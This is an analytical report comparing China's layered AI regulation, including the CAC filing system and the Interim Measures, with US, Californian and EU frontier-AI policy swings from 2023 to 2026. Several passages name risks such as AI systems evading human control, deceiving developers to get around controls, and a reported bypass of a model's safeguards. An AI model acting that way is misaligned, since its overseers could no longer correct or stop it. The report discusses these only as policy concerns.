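# China's AI regulation compared with Western policy swings, 2023–2026

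## Who makes AI rules in China, and which of them bind?

China has no single AI law and instead regulates AI through separate rules, each for one kind of service. The first major rule took effect in March 2022 and covered the algorithms that choose what people see online. Later rules covered AI-made media and chatbots. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese regulators kept adding rules, while the United States adopted, dropped and partly revived federal oversight of advanced AI, and the European Union passed a broad law and then postponed parts of it. Some observers conclude that China's government is more determined than Western governments to control frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time. Others answer that officials wrote the rules to control speech, and would have written much the same ones without any concern about dangerous AI. Both sides can quote Chinese documents, but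 those documents differ greatly in legal force, and the Chinese term for "AI safety" also means "AI security".

### From statute to speech

Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily's English text, 2023), statutes outrank the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and both outrank the rules of a single ministry or agency. Standards, frameworks, Party plans and speeches have less legal force, or none.

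| Instrument | Who issues it | What happens to a firm that ignores it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Whatever the statute provides, up to closure or prosecution | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI clause since January 2026 |
| State Council regulation | State Council, over the premier's signature | Penalties set in the regulation | Internet Information Service Management Rules, a legal basis for later AI rules |
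| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, often several jointly | Warning, order to correct, suspension, modest fine, loss of market access | Recommendation rules (2022), deep synthesis rules (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council or the standards authority it empowers | Penalties from the market regulator | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-made content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authority | No direct penalty | Security requirements for generative AI (2025) |
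| Framework | A technical committee | Nothing | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Party plan | Communist Party Central Committee | Nothing directly, but ministries act on it | Rule-of-law outline of December 2020 |
| Speech | A leader or minister | Nothing directly | Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |

The best-known Chinese AI rules are departmental rules, partly because these are simpler to adopt than statutes. A departmental rule needs a decision at a meeting of the department and the signature of its head, while a statute needs a majority of all members of the Standing Committee. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, approved the text in November and issued it on December 31.

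Departments can make rules quickly, but Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars those rules from adding to the duties of citizens or organisations, or to the department's own powers, without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council. That is why the 2022 rules open by citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. An order to stop training a dangerous model would need the same kind of legal basis, and it is not obvious that statutes about networks, data and privacy provide one.

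A high-ranking law does not necessarily impose duties, either. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, which brought AI into a national statute for the first time, according to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The new clause promises state support for algorithm research and computing power, as well as stronger risk assessment. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, judged that the clause creates no new binding obligations for developers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also finds no detailed duties in it, but points out that it gives later AI rules a legislative basis. Given Article 91, that may be its main use.

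Mandatory standards in China carry the code GB and recommended ones GB/T, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The Standardization Law, as AppInChina translates it, requires firms to implement mandatory standards but only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The market regulator enforces the mandatory standards and penalises firms that do not comply, as Standards Portal notes. The security standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025 is only recommended. However, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that any model must pass a filing with the CAC and meet its standards before it can legally launch in China. A firm that ignores the recommended standard may therefore face no fine but still be unable to launch its model. But *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a Georgetown University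 research centre, calls it unclear how far companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

A firm can disregard a framework, a Party plan or a speech without legal consequence, but an official cannot. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identified the Central Committee's December 2020 outline as the first Party document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Within two years, the CAC had issued binding rules on both. Xi's 2018 statement that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable had a similar effect. By Sheehan's account, it gave policymakers a goal and left the details to them. The instruments with the least legal force are therefore often the earliest sign of a binding rule, though they do not prove that one will come.

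### The bodies behind the rules

The CAC has led AI rulemaking from the start, and it belongs to the Party as much as to the state. Its director since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the general office of the Party commission on cyberspace and serves as a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 map of the American and Chinese agencies. According to Sheehan, the CAC brings an issue before the Central Committee, drafts the rule with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and then invites those ministries to co-sign, which widens support and adds enforcement staff. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the detail that the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors.

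TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. It wrote the Safety Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and remedies, with CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs TC260's AI safety working group, and the vice-chairs come from CNCERT, an industry ministry think tank, a police research institute and a security evaluation centre. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting in March 2026. TC260's priorities for that year included the safety of AI agents and of services in which an AI imitates a human companion.

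The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, and it co-signed both early AI rules. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and enforces network security, also co-signed both. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and set up the committee behind China's first AI ethics principles, but it signed neither rule. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, directs investment in data centres and chips and has gained influence over AI policy, though it is not a technical body. The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, watches for foreign and political threats. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be created quickly (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

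The State Council and the Party leadership stand above them all. According to the Asia Society, two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, have different priorities. Cai Qi favors security and information control, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang favors technology and growth. Sheehan found no sign in 2023 that Xi was personally managing AI rules. Xi's statements set the direction and the outer limits, and ministries and scholars debated the rest.

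No Chinese agency both specialises in assessing the risks of frontier AI and has the power to act on its assessments. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Washington too. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, a network of existing institutions called CnAISDA, does not test models, although several of its members do. Authority over AI services remains with a regulator whose purpose is to govern online content.

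### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against enemies and disorder). Translators have to choose one word or give both, as ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, does when it renders the title of a 2025 think tank report as "AI Safety/Security Governance". The English version of the first Safety Framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the opening principle. The self-assessment that the CAC requires of algorithm providers usually appears in English as a "security" assessment, though Sheehan notes that "safety" would be equally correct.

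Chen Yixin's article of September 2026 shows how broadly "security" can be defined. He first warned that AI is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), referring to political rumours that hostile forces could produce cheaply and in bulk. He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a disruptive jump in the ability to find software flaws, a danger that Western safety researchers would recognise.

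This breadth has led to disagreement. In December 2024 a group of Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign thinking on safeguards against catastrophe was strongly similar. The China Media Project replied that 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed to the CAC's generative AI standards, which put violations of "core socialist values" first in a list of 31 risks. In sample test questions that accompanied the standards, advocacy of human rights is classed as a possible threat to state power.

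The project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programme and praised government policy instead; the third mixed some suggestions with official language. One question to three models is thin evidence, but the answers fit the wider testing surveyed in Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions on Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. These results do not prove that the companies' pledge was empty, but they do mean that readers can tell which dangers a document's drafters had in view only from the particular duties it sets out, not from the word *anquan* in its title.

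### The rules in force before ChatGPT

China had already completed two binding rules when ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. One, on recommendation algorithms, grew out of a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news and video apps let software decide what users saw. Much of the text, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), addresses that worry. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations", fill front pages and trending lists with suitable material, and stop unlawful information from spreading.

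The draft came to cover other concerns as it moved through the bureaucracy. Reporting on food delivery riders' dangerous schedules led to protections for workers dispatched by algorithms. Users gained the right to turn off personalised recommendations, and platforms may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The final version dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory user tags.

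The algorithm registry was the part of the 2022 rules that mattered most for later AI policy. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must file its algorithm type and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. The CAC then has thirty working days to issue a number, and must do so if the papers are complete. As written, the 2022 rules require registration after launch, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the system that grew from them as pre-market approval, in which a failed filing can block a product. Fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,400 to 14,000), and officials may impose them only when a firm refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious. The rules set no fines of their own for breaches of the content duties and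 refer officials to other laws.

The rules on deep synthesis took effect in January 2023. Deep synthesis is an official term for text, sound, images and video that AI has made or altered. The phrase came from the technology company Tencent, which preferred it to "deepfakes". Providers must register users under their real names, prompt them to get consent before editing another person's face or voice, and conspicuously label material that could mislead the public. They must also file with the registry, keep to the "correct political direction" and prevent fake news.

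The CAC issued its deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT's release and soon found them inadequate. Their labeling requirements suited forged videos better than chatbot text, and they covered only services delivered over the internet. By April 2023 the CAC had drafted another rule for generative AI, which took effect as the Interim Measures that August.

### Direction, force and aim

Political will, meaning readiness to adopt and enforce binding rules, is easy to misjudge from a list of documents. One test is whether policy keeps its direction, which can be judged from what a government enacts and what it later withdraws or softens. Another is whether the policy is binding, meaning that a public authority can back it with a penalty, an order or a refusal of market access. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions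 and records legal force separately from content, since voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a statute does and still carry no penalty.

The remaining test is whether the policy is aimed at the dangers of frontier systems. The main danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Others include AI help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

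A government can keep its rules steady for years and enforce them without addressing frontier risks, because much depends on what triggers a duty. China's filing duty applies to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and the Interim Measures kept that trigger for chatbots. The duty therefore covers a mediocre chatbot with a large public but not a far more capable model that a laboratory reserves for its own staff, even if that model writes malware well. When China's first national standards on AI security appeared in final form in 2025, AI Safety in China observed that they, too, continued to address current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

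The reverse mismatch also occurs, when a statement directly addresses frontier danger but doesn't oblige developers to do anything. In July 2026, for example, Xi told the World AI Conference that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute.

Rules that began by regulating content can be extended to other risks. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because regulators can reuse it for each new rule and change what information they require. The CAC could in principle add questions about a model's ability to deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon. It would also need staff able to evaluate the answers and legal grounds to refuse a model if the answers were unsatisfactory.

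## How did AI rules in the United States and Europe change between 2023 and 2026?

Western governments changed course on AI in three ways. Reversing a rule removes the duty it placed on firms. Delaying a rule keeps the duty in law but gives firms longer to comply. A government can also change its stated reason for acting, for example from preventing accidents to keeping technology from rivals, whether or not anyone's duties change. The US federal government reversed its main rule on frontier systems, but California enacted a frontier law of its own, and the European Union's delays did not affect its rules for the most capable models.

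### A federal duty to report, 2023–2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its main requirement for private firms relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

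By most estimates, no model on the market in October 2023 had reached 10²⁶ operations, so the reporting duty was meant for the next generation of models. The order listed three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control was thus an explicit concern of American federal policy in 2023. But the order only required companies to report, so a developer whose tests revealed a dangerous ability could still release the model after informing the government.

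President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), Trump counted the requirement to share test results among Biden's most "radical practices" and argued that it would slow innovation and hand China the lead. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but had not finished it. Because Congress had never written the requirement into law, Trump could end it by revoking the order.

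In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### California's two bills

California's legislature tried to go further than Biden's order. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that a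 test based on size and cost would miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and give the public false confidence.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Two months before the signing, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. SB 53 combines the two approaches, since it identifies developers by the models they train and uses their revenue to decide how much they must do.

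A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. China's filing duty doesn't cover internal models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

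SB 53 is binding, but its penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest firm in the top category. The law also omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown. California officials can punish a developer for breaking its own published framework, but they cannot use SB 53 to stop it from releasing a model.

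### Washington against the state laws

After dropping their own rule, federal politicians tried to stop the states from making theirs. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that was meant, according to the law firm DWT (2025), to help America win the AI race "by preempting or penalizing burdensome state regulation". In it, he told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform national framework that would override state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that some members of Congress, including Republicans, had opposed an earlier draft, and that the final text limited the call for legislation in ways the draft had not.

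An executive order cannot void a state statute, so the administration needed Congress or the courts to do it. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Pillsbury. That law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk. Meanwhile, New York's governor signed a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, in the same month as Trump's order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

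Some of the industry came to accept the state laws as a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build a national framework on rules that states had already tried out. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, identifies these state laws as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress would first write their content into federal law and then bar states from adding more or stricter rules, so that developers would have one set of rules to follow.

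### Voluntary review and a compulsory withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order on government review of such models and invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the postponement to Trump's concern that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that calls from technology leaders, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, had helped stop the signing. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

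*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued as Executive Order 14409 on June 2, requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and may help to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to set this up. The order does not bind developers, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

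PPC Land, a trade news site, described the new arrangement as similar in structure to the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked. Both have the government looking at the same few models. But Biden's order required reports and included evasion of human control among its concerns, while Trump's made access voluntary and selected models by their cyber capabilities. A model skilled at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside Trump's order.

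Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and Mythos lacked some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both products for everyone.

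In a letter that Reuters saw and the Miami Herald reported, Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A warning from another American company seems to have prompted the letter. According to Mayer Brown's summary of public reporting, that company told officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, saying the technique was narrow and the flaws it found were minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave too little detail to settle the dispute.

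The legal basis was also new. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for treating an AI model itself as a controlled item, or for treating remote use of one as an export. Three of the department's advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, had suggested that remote access was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to grant the authority on which the letter relied. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

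On June 26 Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

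### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner argues that the government's voluntary programme works as a licensing system in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It offered the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In Conner's view, the programme was voluntary in name only because the treatment of Anthropic had become an implicit threat to every other developer.

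In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The text was still not public on October 13, when Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Trump's opponents were not the only ones to make this complaint. Fortune (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said the company instead got a "standardless export letter". Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been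 legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of a statute or court review, and he fears that a president could use such discretion to favour allies or punish critics.

By October 2026, US officials could delay a launch, which is the feature of a licensing system that matters most to developers. Unlike an ordinary licensing system, however, the American arrangement had no publicly known criteria, application process or way to appeal. The evidence comes from two cases in a single month, which show that the government can stop a release but not that every developer now needs its approval. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to give the system a legal basis, including the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian agency.

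Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump has governed throughout by broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rules, so the June order was not a change of course. That describes his method fairly, but Anthropic's customers still lost a product in June 2026 under an administration that had taken office promising to leave the industry alone.

### The European Union's law and its delay

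The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 as a regulation, which binds firms directly in all member states. Most of the Act concerns uses of AI. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and applies to any company that offers them in Europe, including American and Chinese ones.

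The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Californian threshold, poses such risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble includes problems of human control among the systemic risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

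These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026), though models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including through fines, on August 2, 2026. Until then, it had to rely on cooperation. On June 1, 2026, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land.

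On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Providers of generative AI already on the market before August 2, 2026, got four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to mark their output as artificial.

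According to the preamble, the delay happened because technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise firms were late, which made compliance costlier than expected. During the delay, people will encounter high-risk systems that do not yet have to comply with the Act, so it is hard to accept the preamble's claim that the level of protection stays the same. Some changes also go beyond timing. Firms no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to support its development, and most rules for AI in machinery moved from the Act to a separate law.

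The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and its preamble does not propose weakening the duties for systemic risk. It made the law stricter in some respects. Starting December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, more authority over products built on a company's own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

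### Did the West move as one?

The steps in date order show how little the Western governments had in common.

| Date | Step | Who was bound, and to what | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, to report | New duty |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Nobody yet; duties phased in from 2025 | New law |
| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Nobody | Bill rejected |
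| January 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | Nobody any longer | Reversal |
| August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models | Developers offering models in the EU | New duty, on schedule |
| December 2025 | US order against state AI laws | Federal agencies | Attempt to reverse other governments' rules |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Frontier developers, to publish and report | New duty |
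| June 2, 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | Change of stated reason |
| June 12–30, 2026 | US export controls on two models | Anthropic alone | New restriction, then reversal |
| July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus | Providers of high-risk systems, but later | Delay |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Developers offering models in the EU | New powers, on schedule |

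Only the United States reversed binding rules on frontier systems, namely Biden's reporting duty and its own export controls. Its stated reasons for its AI policy also changed the most. In 2023 they included the risk of AI evading human control, in January 2025 they were innovation and competition with China, and by June 2026 they were hacking and foreign espionage. The United Kingdom promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. It relied on voluntary testing by its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute.

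The duties that the EU postponed concern uses such as hiring software and medical devices, so the delay is weaker evidence of wavering over frontier AI than it first appears. The EU kept to the dates it had set in 2024 for the most capable models. Developers of those models could first be fined on August 2, 2026, in the same weeks that the White House was completing a framework it would not publish. California went from having no frontier law to having a binding one, but only after its governor had rejected the version that would have forbidden dangerous releases.

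A comparison of China with "the West" therefore depends a good deal on which Western government is chosen. Compared with the US federal government, almost any government that kept its rules in place would look steady. The EU is a harder comparison because its statute names systemic risk, applies to companies from any country, and gives a regulator the power to recall a model. The Commission has held that power only since August 2026, so it is still unknown how firmly it will use it.

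## What must a generative AI service pass before the Chinese public may use it?

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test the model against a list of 31 risks, send the results to the internet regulator (the CAC) and obtain a filing number. The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on July 10, 2023. Unlike the Californian and European rules for frontier models, the Measures apply to models of any size that the public can use. The tests mostly concern what the model writes, and none measures whether the model could act outside its operators' control or help someone build a weapon.

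### Who falls under the Interim Measures

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to the translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Offering a model through a programming interface (API) also counts as a service. The Measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that only develop generative AI or use it themselves. A laboratory therefore doesn't need to file its internal models under the Measures, however capable they are.

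The exemption leaves some cases unclear, such as a model that one firm supplies to another for internal work. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported both internal use and supply between such organisations. They add that the older rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis have no such exemption, so a service sold only to businesses may fall outside the Measures but still have duties under those rules.

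The Measures cover foreign services that people in mainland China can use. Under Article 20, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. Sun and Zeng connect Article 20 to the trade in foreign accounts. ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but shortly after its release sellers were offering logins on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

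### What providers owe the state and their users

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve ideals that the Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Such ideals would be hard to test for, but the article also bans specific content, including incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The rest of the article resembles EU rules. Providers must take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property, avoid harming people's health, reputation or privacy, and try to make their output more accurate.

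Under Article 7, training data and any underlying model must come from lawful sources. Providers need consent, or another legal ground, to train on personal information. They must take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. Article 8 requires providers to train the people who label training examples and to spot-check their work.

The Measures treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates, even though a user's prompt triggers the output. Sun and Zeng say it is unclear how far this responsibility extends, because the CAC's earlier rules on online content used "producer" for people and organisations that create or publish content themselves. Providers must sign a service agreement with registered users, keep their inputs confidential, collect no unnecessary personal information, and respond to users' requests to see, correct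 or delete their personal information. They must also run a complaints channel and guard minors against addiction to the service.

A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must warn, restrict or cut off that person, keep the records and report to the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop and remove it, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and report the content too.

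Article 17 sets out which services need the regulator's approval. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 recommendation rules. The Measures do not define the phrase, but the CAC's 2018 provisions on security assessments apply it to services such as forums, blogs and chat rooms. Pi and colleagues found that in practice the requirements cover every AI service open to the public, including image generators and APIs that ordinary users can access.

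Officials can also inspect a service after launch. Article 19 requires the provider to explain the sources and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. Sun and Zeng interpret this as requiring providers to hand over the data and algorithms themselves, but the text requires only explanations and "necessary" technical and data support.

### What the CAC softened between April and July 2023

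The CAC published a draft of the Measures on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. The table compares the final text with that draft, as given in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of output | Generated content must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy, depending on the type of service |
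| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve them |
| Assessment and filing | Every service for the public, before launch | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people; no time stated |
| Forbidden output | Provider prevents a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Provider corrects the model, with no deadline, and reports to the authorities |
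| Profiling of users from their inputs | Banned | No ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
| Real names | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; officials may still suspend the service |

No developer could have met several of the abandoned duties. A language model trained on a large part of the internet will sometimes state falsehoods, and its developer cannot guarantee that every document in the training data is true. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The final text also gained articles encouraging innovation, domestic chips and shared data. Its signatories grew to include the science and industry ministries and the planning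 agency, whose job is to promote AI.

The final text relaxed the draft's political restrictions less. It dropped a vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order, but added bans on content that harms national security, national interests or the nation's image. It also removed the draft's only reference to a dangerous skill, writing malicious software, which the draft had listed among the reasons to cut off a user. The final version refers only to "illegal activities".

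Some changes mattered less than they appear to. The real-name clause disappeared, but the deep synthesis rules still require real names. The exemption for research may also have been a smaller concession than it looks in English. DigiChina's translation applies the draft to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services, while the Chinese sentence covers those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final text therefore mostly spelled out an existing limit.

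Article 6 of the draft required every public service to file. The final text narrowed that duty, although Sun and Zeng present it as a counterweight to the lighter penalties. Article 17 of the final text also drops the draft's word "before", and the 2022 rules it refers to let a provider file after launch. Providers have to wait for approval because of how officials run the filing system.

### Two filing tracks and a shorter route

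A company that offers the public a chatbot built on its own model must complete two filings with Chinese regulators, one for the algorithm service and one for the large model. The algorithm filing dates from the 2022 recommendation rules and covers how the service affects its users. The large-model filing, which developed after the Interim Measures, covers the model itself, including its training data and safety measures.

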